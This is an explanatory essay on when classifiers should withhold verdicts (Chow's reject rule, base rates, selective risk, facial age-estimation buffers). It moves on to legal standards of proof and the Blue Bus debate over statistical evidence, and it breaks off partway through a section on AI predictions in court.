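# When an AI system should withhold a yes-or-no verdict on probabilistic evidence

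## How a probability becomes a verdict, and when it is better to give none

Many of the AI systems that police, moderate or monitor people are classifiers, which are programs that sort cases, such as photographs, essays or chat logs, into a fixed set of classes. Most of them work with numbers internally, such as a face-matching program's similarity score or a cheating detector's probability that a student broke the rules. Users usually want a simpler answer, such as match or no match, cheating or honest, dangerous or safe. An answer that puts a case in one class without giving a degree of confidence is a categorical judgment, or verdict.

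Someone has to set the probability threshold for a verdict, and they can also decide that some cases will get no verdict. Machine learning researchers call withholding a verdict abstention, or the reject option. They call it deferral when the system passes the case to another decision maker, usually a person. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest on the subject. Interest has grown as classifiers have come into use for decisions about people. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists job candidate screening, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and credit scoring as fields where giving no output can be better than risking a wrong one.

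### Calibration and base rates

Whether to trust a probability depends first on whether the system that produced it is calibrated. A system is calibrated when about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out true, and the same holds for every other probability. Nobody can check calibration on a single student, who either cheated or did not, because it is a property of many cases together.

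The simplest way to turn a probability into a verdict is to set a threshold, a value above which the system or its user acts. For example, an imaginary detector that flags essays above some threshold catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest students. That 1% is its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags.

To work out how likely a flagged student is to be guilty, a lecturer needs the base rate as well as those two figures. The base rate is how common cheating is among the students whom the university checks. With all three, the lecturer can calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. A lecturer who sees only the two figures may well conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty, but they don't justify that conclusion.

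Suppose the university runs 100,000 essays through the detector, and 10% of the students cheat. The detector then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 cheats and 900 of the 90,000 honest students. Of 9,900 flags, 9,000 are right, or 91%. At another university only 1% cheat. There the same detector flags 900 of 1,000 cheats and 990 of 99,000 honest students, so a flag is right 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. If one student in a thousand cheats, the figure drops to 8%. In general, with catch rate s, false positive rate f and base rate b,

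positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The detector was the same at both universities, but the number of honest people it could wrongly flag was different. A system can therefore lose calibration without any change to its software. If a developer had tuned the detector at the first university and printed "91%" beside every flag, that label would have been accurate there but badly overconfident at the second.

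### The cost of each mistake

From here on, we assume that p, the probability that this student cheated, is calibrated. We cannot choose the threshold by accuracy alone, because the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let L_FP be the harm from a false accusation (a false positive) and L_FN the harm from a miss (a false negative). We assume that correct verdicts do no harm.

If the university accuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L_FP. If it clears the student, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × L_FN. Accusing is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × L_FP is less than p × L_FN, and rearranging gives the rule: accuse when

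p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN).

The threshold for accusing a student depends only on how bad a false accusation is relative to a miss. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. This happens to equal the probability that a flagged student at the first university is guilty (9,000 out of 9,900), so accusing and clearing that student would be equally bad on average. At the second university, the probability is far below this threshold.

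### Chow's rule

When an essay is doubtful, a lecturer can usually read the student's drafts, hold an interview, or hand the file to a colleague instead of giving a verdict. The cost of abstaining, c, should also be counted. It includes the reviewer's time, the delay, the strain on the waiting student, and any mistakes the reviewer makes.

Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, L_FP the loss from a false accusation, L_FN the loss from wrongly clearing someone, and c the loss from giving no verdict. Accusing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p) × L_FP < c, which means p > 1 − c/L_FP. Clearing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p × L_FN < c, which means p < c/L_FN. When p is between c/L_FN and 1 − c/L_FP, giving no verdict has the lowest expected loss. This is Chow's 1970 rule, in a form that allows for unequal losses.

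Put L_FP at 10, L_FN at 1 and c at 0.5. The university should then accuse above 0.95, clear below 0.5 and abstain in between, where without the option to abstain it would have had a single threshold at 0.91. The expected costs look like this:

| Probability of cheating | Cost of accusing | Cost of clearing | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | clear |
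| 0.48 | 5.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | clear |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | abstain |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | accuse |

The flag from the first university, which was a toss-up earlier, is now a clear case for review. The flag from the second university comes out just under 0.5, so with the errors weighted this way, the right response is to do nothing. A university that was more concerned about missed cheating would get a different answer, and it should, because the result depends on the values people put into the formula.

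The middle zone, where the system asks for a review, is wider when c is smaller. It runs from 0.1 to 0.99 at c = 0.1, but only from 0.8 to 0.92 at c = 0.8. The zone vanishes once c reaches L_FP × L_FN / (L_FP + L_FN), which is 10/11 for these losses. The two limits then meet at the old single threshold, and a review never has a lower expected loss than the better of the two verdicts.

Textbook versions of the rule are simpler because they give every mistake the same penalty, 1. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the limits as c and 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining, and the middle zone disappears when c reaches one half. *Abstaining machine learning* (Schuster, 2025), a philosophical study of such systems, states the same condition for any number of classes, which is that abstaining must carry a smaller penalty than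 a random guess.

The rule needs accurate probabilities only near its two limits, and a rough estimate is enough elsewhere. With equal costs and c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the verdict is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both lie above 0.8.

### Coverage and selective risk

All this assumes that someone can put a number on the harm of a false accusation, but often nobody can or will. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to set a sensible penalty for the handover. They instead describe an abstaining system by two measurable quantities.

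Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a detector gives verdicts on 80,000 of 100,000 essays and gets 800 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%. In the notation of El-Yaniv and Wiener, a selection function g(x) is 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is then the average of g, and selective risk is the average of error × g, divided by coverage. Selective prediction, the study of predictors that may abstain, is largely about the trade-off between coverage and selective risk.

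A designer can set the highest error rate they will tolerate and look for the rule that answers the most cases within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. Or, as Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, they can set the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system answers, and look for the rule that makes the fewest errors. The second approach suits an office whose staff can review only 200 cases a month.

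Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how many answers image classifiers had to withhold to reach a lower error rate. Their procedure takes a trained network and a set of labelled images not used in training, and sorts the images by the network's confidence. It then tries a confidence cut-off, counts the mistakes among the images above it, and computes a statistical upper limit on the true error rate. It repeats this, halving the search range each time, to find a cut-off whose limit is just below the target error rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it had to classify every image. With a target of 5%, it could still classify 96% of the test images. That share fell to 90% with a target of 3%, and to 79% with a target of 1%.

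The system gained the last few points of accuracy by withholding many correct answers. At the 1% target, it gave no answer on roughly 1,070 of 5,000 test images. This avoided about 290 mistakes, but nearly three out of four of the withheld answers would have been right. If the withheld cases are students waiting for a hearing, the system would have judged most of them correctly without one.

The error rate depends heavily on how well the confidence score separates easy cases from hard ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with the network answering 60% of the images. The network's own highest output value gave an error rate of 10%, while a score that measured how much the answer varied under random changes to the network gave more than 20%. Chow's rule needs real probabilities, but these scores don't have to be calibrated. Higher scores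 only have to go with fewer mistakes, because the labelled images show what error rate each cut-off produces.

Zero error is a bad target because any system can bring its selective risk to zero by never answering. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that sometimes this is the only way to guarantee it. For linear classifiers, which divide cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they constructed a distribution of cases on which a learner that guarantees zero error must withhold a verdict on every case. Requiring that a detector never accuse an innocent student may, in effect, rule out using the detector.

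Selective risk also combines the two kinds of mistake, so all the errors of a detector with a selective risk of 1% might be false accusations. One remedy is to set a separate target for each verdict. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from an open-source software library, does this for a program that marks answers as fabricated or not. It sets targets of at least 80% correct for "fabricated" verdicts and 85% for "not fabricated" verdicts, with abstention on no more than 20% of cases. The method returns two limits, 0.40 and 0.50. Compared with a single threshold at 0.40, abstaining on about 8% of cases raises the share of "fabricated" verdicts that are correct from 82% to 88%. The scores are simulated, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about how any real LLM judge performs.

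Current methods for language models follow much the same plan. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) choose the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below the target. If no threshold meets this condition, their procedure reports failure. They stress that setting a threshold on a raw uncertainty score by intuition guarantees nothing. Their own guarantee holds only if the cases in use resemble those in the calibration sample.

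### Four reasons to give no verdict

Chow's rule accounts for only one reason to abstain, a middling probability. There are at least three others, and raising or lowering the limits does not address them.

The familiar case is a middling probability, as when an essay has some features of honest work and some of cheating, and p comes out at 0.7. Schuster calls abstaining here ambiguity abstention and compares it with suspension of judgment in philosophy, which means neither believing nor disbelieving something. On the account Schuster uses, people mostly suspend judgment as a fallback, when they lack a good enough reason to believe or disbelieve it. A system that abstains on an ambiguous input likewise has evidence for each class but not enough to choose one. More evidence about the case itself may resolve the ambiguity, so it is useful for the system to report the probability along with the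 evidence for each side.

A different problem arises when the probability itself is unreliable. Schuster describes a classifier that has learned to tell four breeds of dog apart and is then given a picture of a cat, so every answer available to it is wrong. In another example, the classifier is given a picture of a dog in the snow after training only on summer photographs. A right answer exists, but the classifier has had no chance to learn it. Schuster calls withholding an answer in these cases outlier abstention. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical example, a model that withholds its prediction for patients younger than any in its training data. In such cases p can come out at 0.97 as easily as at 0.6, so a limit on p will not identify them. The system needs a separate test of how far the new case is from its training data.

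Schuster's comparison treats an outlier as a positive reason to suspend judgment, because the strangeness of the input is itself evidence that the system should not answer. The match with philosophy is loose, since the standard examples of positive reasons, a cup on the border between blue and green and a ticket in a fair lottery, look more like ambiguity than like a cat among dogs. The distinction between ambiguity and outliers still matters in practice, because more evidence may settle an ambiguous essay, while an outlier calls for a different tool or broader training data.

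Poor calibration is also a reason to withhold a verdict, even when every case looks familiar. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes as a partial fix. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the exact knowledge the rule requires is impossible to get in practice. That slightly overstates the problem, because the rule needs accurate probabilities only near its thresholds. But a system moved from a university where 10% of students cheat to one where 1% do can be wrong near those thresholds.

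A probability can be high and correct even when the evidence behind it is of the wrong kind. Suppose that 96 of the 100 students in an exam hall copied from one another, and nobody can tell which four did not. For each student p is 0.96, which is perfectly calibrated and above the limit of 0.95. On the costs used earlier, accusing all 100 costs 40, because four innocent people suffer a harm of 10 each, while sending everyone to review costs 50, so accusing them is the choice with the lower cost. Many people will feel that this is wrong, because the only evidence about any particular student is that he or she was in the room. This is bare statistical evidence, which makes a claim about a person probable only through facts about a group to which that person belongs. Lawyers have long disputed whether it can satisfy a legal standard of proof, the strength that evidence must have before a court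 or official may find a fact proved. A system that abstains for this reason can still report the probability with confidence, but it should say what the probability is based on and that evidence about the individual is missing.

The remaining reason to withhold a verdict is that the decision may belong to somebody else, however strong the evidence is. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports in a 2026 briefing that the Home Office plans to test software that estimates age from a face. The software could be used from 2027 in asylum cases where officials must decide whether a person who arrived alone is a child. Its estimate would be advisory and would not automate the decision, so the official would still give the verdict.

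Deferring a case this way does not guarantee a better verdict. According to POST, 17% of the people officials first took for adults between July and December 2025 later turned out to be children. The value of c therefore has to account for errors made by the people who receive the deferred cases.

### Age checks with a buffer zone

Facial age estimation already uses a rule of this type at very large scale. The software estimates a person's age from a photograph, and the estimate is never exact. Around the ages of 16 to 18, the best systems are off by about 2.5 years on average, according to Home Office guidance that POST cites. Services therefore set a challenge age some years above the legal limit. Anyone whose estimate is above it gets in, while anyone below it has to pass a stronger check, such as a document scan or a credit card check, as PPC Land's *facial age estimation* explains.

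A 17-year-old can pass as 18 if the system overestimates their age by only one year. With a challenge age of 21, the error must be four years, and with a challenge age of 25, eight. But a higher challenge age also means that more adults with young faces must produce documents that the law did not strictly require of them. According to PPC Land, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests these systems, uses the term "ineffectiveness" for under-age people passing unchallenged and "inconvenience" for adults being sent to a needless second check.

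The scheme has the three outcomes of Chow's rule, but the face estimate alone can produce only one of the two verdicts, "old enough". Even someone who looks twelve goes on to the document check, and any refusal happens there. This makes sense if a document check is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly shutting out an adult, but not for people who have no documents.

Services apply this principle unevenly. Both POST and PPC Land give 25 as the usual challenge age for a limit of 18. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), for which the UK communications regulator questioned the services directly, found that 21 was the most common value, in a range from 20 to 25. Only just under two-thirds of the services with facial age estimation had a challenge age. Two pornography services used estimation software without one, and one of these described a model that returned a plain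 yes or no for the legal age in each country. Ofcom called the absence of a buffer or an equivalent safeguard concerning, because borderline children could then pass as adults. These choices matter because the 32 services in the study completed over 69 million age checks of all kinds between July and December 2025.

Abstaining also requires another way to decide the case. Ofcom found that many services had no appeal process, and that some only let users who disputed the result try the same method again. For an adult in that position, a request for more proof amounts to a refusal.

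A lower age limit makes the same difficulty worse. The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed in October. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*, it accepts four methods, including facial age estimation, with photo ID as part of the process. Ofcom expects that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will need to take action to get access. They are old enough to be let in, but facial age estimation would place them inside any sensible buffer, and for them c is the trouble of obtaining an identity document.

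## The Blue Bus case and legal standards of proof

Judges and juries also have to reach verdicts on uncertain evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on the action the court or official is about to take against someone. Most such decisions in the United States use one of four standards of proof, and courts in other English-speaking countries use similar versions of some of them.

| Standard | Typical use | Usual wording | Number |
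|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | US arrests and searches | A fair probability of crime | None |
| Balance of probabilities (US: preponderance of the evidence) | Most civil lawsuits | More likely true than not | Usually read as over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | US cases with more at stake than money, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | Highly probable | None |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | No reasonable doubt remains | None |

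The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with a number that lawyers broadly agree on. Once a claim meets that standard, the court treats it as fully true for the rest of the case. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross quotes the Scottish judge Lord Prosser, who explained in 1998 that civil courts treat what is probable as proved.

Courts have mostly refused to put figures on the other three. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be expressed as a percentage, so police who arrest someone based on a face match have no official figure to compare with the software's score. Individual judges will give a figure when asked. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a 1960s survey in which almost a third of the judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 1, which would rule out any conviction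 if taken literally. Over two-thirds put it at 0.95 or less.

The threshold formula from the previous section helps explain why the standards differ. In a civil case, wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving an injured plaintiff unpaid, so the threshold is 50%. For criminal cases, lawyers often quote the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read that as a ratio of harms, the threshold is about 91%, the same as in the cheating example. This is only a rough reading of Blackstone, and no court instructs jurors to use it.

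### When the court is not persuaded

A civil court has no equivalent of the middle zone in Chow's rule, where giving no verdict has the lowest expected loss. It has to decide the claim even if it cannot tell who caused the accident. The law therefore gives one side the burden of proof, and that side loses if its evidence falls short. Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (2020) reproduces model instructions for US civil juries. The version for the Third Circuit, one of the federal appeal regions, compares the evidence to weights on a pair of scales. The plaintiff has to tip the scales somewhat to their side, or the verdict must be for the defendant.

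The burden of proof serves the same purpose in court as abstention does elsewhere, but it is harsher on the side that carries it. A plaintiff who fails to prove a claim usually loses it for good, whereas a university that abstains on an essay can still interview the student the following week. In criminal cases, the prosecution carries the burden, and "not guilty" means only that it failed to prove its case. The verdict covers both a defendant the jurors believe is innocent and one they think is 85% likely to be guilty.

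For centuries Scotland had a third verdict, "not proven", which seemed to separate those two people. Legally it was an acquittal, with the same consequences as "not guilty". In September 2025 the Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it for trials beginning on or after 1 January 2026. Ministers argued that the verdict had no legal definition and confused jurors and the public. They also said it could stigmatise the person acquitted and deny the complainer (the Scots law term for the alleged victim) a sense of resolution.

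The same reform raised the majority needed to convict from eight of fifteen jurors to ten. One worry was that jurors who would have chosen "not proven" might convict instead. In the largest mock-jury study for the Scottish Government, published in 2019, individual jurors were less likely to favour conviction when "not proven" was available. However, the evidence is thin. A meta-analysis, *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, found only ten studies to combine, and some used written transcripts or audio recordings instead of a realistic trial.

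"Not proven" is a poor test of abstention in general, because it did not lead to further inquiry or a second hearing with better evidence. The jury could express its doubt, but the accused went free just as after any other acquittal.

### From Smith v. Rapid Transit to the Blue Bus

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about 40 miles an hour. She swerved and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Only Rapid Transit had a licence to run a bus line on that street. According to its timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip that included Main Street. Smith sued the company.

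The trial judge directed a verdict for Rapid Transit, so the jury never considered whose bus it was, and the state's highest court agreed. Spalding (1945) wrote for the court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* that a private or chartered bus could have been using the street. The "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured Smith somewhat, but this was not enough. Proof required "actual belief" in the claim, though some doubt could remain. Spalding took two comparisons from an earlier case. If coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, that doesn't show that a particular undescribed car is coloured. Similarly, the fact that most men die of something other than cancer doesn't show that a particular man did.

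Thomson points out that the evidence in the case was entirely non-statistical. Law teachers later added the figures. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, discusses a version in which a bus hits a car late at night and the car's driver cannot identify the bus. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town, and nobody disputes the negligence or the injury. Since 80% is well above 50%, the driver should apparently win, but Schauer writes that the overwhelming majority of American courts would rule against her.

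Refusing to hold Blue liable on statistics alone leads to more wrong verdicts. Suppose Blue's buses caused 80 of 100 such accidents. A court that always rules for Blue is wrong 80 times, compared with 20 for a court that always rules against it, and in each of those 80 cases an injured person gets nothing from the company that caused the injury. But always ruling against Blue makes it pay for all 100 accidents while its competitor pays for none.

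The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a similar case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove payment. They pick a spectator at random and sue for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard of proof if that standard requires only a probability above 50%. The organisers could then sue every spectator in turn, win each time, and collect 1,000 admission fees, though only 501 people owed one.

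A statistician might suggest charging each spectator 50.1% of the ticket price. Schauer explains that this replaces the verdict with an expected value, and that the driver with $1,000 of damage would likewise recover $800 from Blue. The totals would be correct, but at the rodeo the 499 spectators who had paid would each pay half as much again, and the 501 others would get in for half price. Courts rarely award damages this way. They generally award full damages at 51% and nothing at 49%, and Schauer suspects that this all-or-nothing practice causes much of the difficulty.

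### Wells's experiments

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published experiments showing that ordinary people share the courts' reluctance. Mock jurors read about a woman who saw a bus kill her dog but could not identify the bus. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the bus traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company 20%. Another group learned that an attendant at a weighing station had recorded a blue bus on the road at the time, and that the attendant's records were wrong 20% of the time.

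Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second. The jurors understood the numbers, so arithmetic errors don't explain the gap. A model in which people simply compare a probability with a threshold doesn't explain it either, since both groups gave about the same probability.

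Wells's own explanation was that jurors want the verdict to bear on whether the evidence is true. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's record was wrong, but the traffic figures are true whichever bus it was.

A further pair of experiments tested this with tyre tracks. In one version, an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's. In the other, the official used a matching technique that was right 80% of the time, and said he believed that a blue bus was responsible. Jurors again put the probability at around 80% on average in both versions, but they tended to find against the company only in the second, where the official had stated a belief that could turn out to be wrong.

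Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, proposed instead that jurors were reluctant to find Blue liable when they could easily imagine that the other company caused the accident. The researchers repeated the version with the confident official, but had him admit under cross-examination that a grey bus could have caused the accident. Jurors were less willing to find against Blue when they could more easily picture a grey bus causing the accident, although their probability estimates stayed the same.

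These experiments describe how people decide, but the reluctance might be a mistake. Other psychologists later added a witness whom cross-examination exposed as unreliable, and the testimony still changed verdicts without changing the estimated probabilities. Such unreliable testimony seems to give no good reason to change a verdict. If an AI system's output looks like testimony ("this is a match"), people may act on it more readily than on a percentage based on the same evidence.

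### Why 80% might not be enough

Philosophers have tried to find a better reason for the courts' refusal. Thomson argues that the evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. She replaces the buses with taxis, six in ten of which belong to Red Cab. A witness who says that the taxi looked red gives individualised evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. News that Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl is also individualised evidence, because it would help to explain why one of them was weaving across the road. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

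Thomson compares the verdict to a claim to know something. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so the probability that Bert will lose is 95%. Bert loses, but Alfred did not know this would happen, because his belief was true partly by luck. Adding more tickets to the lottery would not change this. If Alfred had told Bert "I know you'll lose" and Bert had thrown the tickets away, Bert would have had a right to complain. Jurors are in a more serious position than Alfred, because the court will act on their words. Thomson thinks they treat a defendant unjustly if their verdict is correct only by luck.

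In her criminal example, two men who each want Summers dead fire at him independently, one with 95 pellets and the other with five. A single pellet kills him. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%, but most readers will be uneasy about convicting him of murder (as opposed to attempted murder) on that basis.

Thomson's theory allows some statistics to count as individualised evidence. For example, if a firm's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, the figures count because an intention to discriminate would explain both them and the rejection of a particular applicant.

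Thomson is less clear about why a court should insist on a causal link. She says that individualised evidence supplies a "guarantee", but concedes that a witness who reports seeing a red taxi can be wrong, and may well be less reliable than a good statistic. Krauss repeats an objection by the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman that the law doesn't distinguish between evidence with the right causal connection and evidence without it. Wells's tyre tracks are also a problem for Thomson. The bus left the tracks, and their shape depended on a feature more common in one fleet than the other, so the evidence seems to have the causal link she asks for. Most mock jurors still refused to act on it. Their refusal counts against her suggestion that a missing causal link is what makes people uneasy, though it doesn't refute her theory of what justice requires.

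In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher analyzed the problem in terms of sensitivity. They call a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. A verdict based on Blue's market share is insensitive, because Blue would still have had 80% of the buses if a competitor's bus had caused the accident. An eyewitness would probably have given different testimony in that case.

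Their argument, as Krauss summarises it, is about incentives, and they do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. Someone deciding whether to climb the rodeo fence knows that a statistical verdict will depend on how many other people climbed it. Paying admission does not reduce the risk of losing in court, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives no reason to pay.

The incentive argument works better for the rodeo than for the buses. If Blue has to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, it still saves money each time one of its drivers avoids an accident. Only the smaller company has no financial reason to prevent these accidents, because it never pays for them. If courts reject the statistics, neither company pays when nobody can identify the bus, so neither has that reason. Always finding for Blue is also just as insensitive, since the court would reach the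 same verdict if a blue bus had caused the accident. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher give courts a good reason to encourage people to collect better evidence, but it is less clear that they explain who should win when none exists.

The philosopher Martin Smith asks whether an error would call for an explanation. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was not, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light, a lapse of memory or a lie. If Blue runs 80% of the buses and the bus belonged to another company, the error needs no such explanation, because one bus in five belongs to another company. Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need an explanation of this kind. On this view, market share gives no such support at any percentage.

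This distinction fits many people's intuitions about Blue Bus, but in other cases it leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. An unrelated person's DNA can match a sample by coincidence, and a coincidence needs no special explanation. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, therefore lists Smith among the philosophers whose views cast doubt on convictions that rest on a DNA match alone, however small the chance of error. Smith also accepts that courts should sometimes hold a defendant liable when the claim is less than 50% likely. A court that followed the theory consistently would therefore make more mistakes than necessary, and the people harmed could reasonably ask what they had gained in return.

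Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, and that people can know probabilistic claims. In a criminal trial the jury must know that guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, and in a civil trial it must know that the defendant is probably liable. A civil court can therefore rule for a plaintiff despite real doubt. In her view, bare statistics do not give the required knowledge, even when they make the claim very probable.

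Krauss grants for the sake of argument that statistics cannot give knowledge, and asks why courts should need it. Under the model civil instructions that Krauss collected from four federal circuits, jurors decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. The instructions do not mention a defendant's right to a jury that *knows* that it is. They are not decisive, since jurors hear simplified versions of the law and the court in Smith's case required "actual belief". But Moss needs a separate argument for why an injured person should go without compensation when the jury is justified in thinking the claim highly probable and lacks only knowledge.

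### In defence of statistical verdicts

Krauss would let courts convict or impose liability on statistics alone. Krauss starts from a presumption that courts should give all relevant evidence the weight it deserves, because ignoring it leads to more wrong verdicts. Critics of statistical evidence tend to focus on unfairness to the defendant, and Krauss wants them to count the harm to crime victims, future victims and injured plaintiffs too. Krauss also says philosophers overstate how far courts agree with them, because US civil courts have accepted statistical proof where a harm was collective or where nobody could tell exactly who was responsible.

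Ross's argument about civil law uses an example from British courts. Many workers who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several negligent employers later developed mesothelioma, a painful and usually fatal cancer. A popular medical theory held that a single fibre could cause it. If so, one employer was responsible, but nobody could say which. Under the ordinary rule, each employer could blame the others, and the worker would lose against all of them.

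In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception that let workers in this position recover damages from employers who had increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, which is close to the statistician's solution. Parliament reversed this limit for mesothelioma within months, so a victim could again claim the full amount from any one responsible employer.

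The asbestos cases show that a rule against bare statistics can be unjust to a whole class of victims. They support a verdict against Blue less directly because, as Ross recognises, the two situations differ. Every employer covered by the exception had negligently exposed the worker to asbestos, but Blue did nothing wrong if a competitor's bus caused the accident. Thomson draws the same contrast between Red Cab, which may be blameless, and the gunman with 95 pellets, who at least attempted murder.

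Ross's 2020 paper challenges the idea that statistics are never enough. Suppose Blue runs 75% of the buses on a route and Red runs the other 25%. An investigator finds tyre marks that only one brand of tyre could have made. According to insurance records, 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's have that brand. Police also find a hubcap of a type fitted to 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of Red's. Ross finds it hard to accept that the injured pedestrian should still lose.

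If tyres and hubcaps vary independently within each fleet, we can calculate how strong this evidence is. The odds start at 3 to 1 for Blue. The tyre marks are 18 times as likely if the bus was Blue's (90/5), which raises the odds to 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The hubcap is 48 times as likely if the bus was Blue's (96/2), which raises the odds to 2,592 to 1, or about 99.96%.

Ross counts all of this as statistical evidence and concludes that the problem with the original case cannot be that its evidence is statistical. That seems right, but Thomson could reply that the marks and the hubcap are individualised evidence, because the bus left them behind, and that only the 75% figure is bare statistical evidence. The example is therefore a stronger objection to a general distrust of statistical evidence than to Thomson's theory.

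Ross also gives a criminal version. In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard, and police later recapture one of the hundred. His DNA matches the main profile on a knife from the scene, and a random person would have a one in ten million chance of matching. The small pool of suspects matters a great deal here. Thomson, by contrast, imagines a killer with a combination of features that one man in ten million shares. In a world of a billion men, 100 fit the description, so based on the features alone, each has only a 1% chance of being the killer.

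The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo are among those who think the problem starts with the use of percentages. They hold that jurors compare the two sides' explanations and judge which is more plausible by how well each fits together and how much it leaves out. *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) argues that this theory does not compete with probability theory, because Allen and Pardo describe the task of comparing explanations and probability theory supplies a method for doing it. Lazic likens this to the difference between saying that a computer sorts numbers and specifying the procedure it uses. If plausibility judgments obey some basic rules of consistency, the ratio of two explanations' plausibility equals the odds of one against the other given the evidence.

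This does little to resolve the Blue Bus case, though it may well settle an argument among theorists. The odds are 4 to 1 whether they come from market share or from a record that is right 80% of the time, so the method gives no reason to treat the two differently. Lazic suggests discounting incomplete evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c between 0 and 1. If we treat Blue's market share as evidence with a ratio of 4, start from even odds and set c at 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Blue still loses, as it would for any c above zero. In the shotgun case, the same discount reduces odds of 19 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1, or 81%, which is below the probability most judges say a criminal conviction requires. Discounting for missing evidence can therefore explain caution in criminal courts, but not why the driver loses a civil case.

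### Turning an AI's prediction into a ruling

Artificial intelligence could bring many more such percentages into court. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett distinguish between predicting a fact and predicting what a court would decide. In their example, a speeding car forces a cyclist off the road. Software reads a blurry image of the number plate and gives an 80% chance that the car belonged to Xavier, who drives for a delivery company. Other software compares Xavier's working arrangements with past cases and gives an 80% chance that a court would call him an employee, which would make the company liable.

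Casey and Niblett would keep the ordinary rule for the number plate and treat anything over 50% as established, because there is a right answer and the rule minimises mistakes. They compare it to guessing the colours of 100 balls, 80 of them black. Someone who always says "black" gets 80 right, while someone who says "black" 80 times and "white" 20 times can expect to get 64 plus 4, or 68 (the article gives 72, apparently an arithmetical slip).

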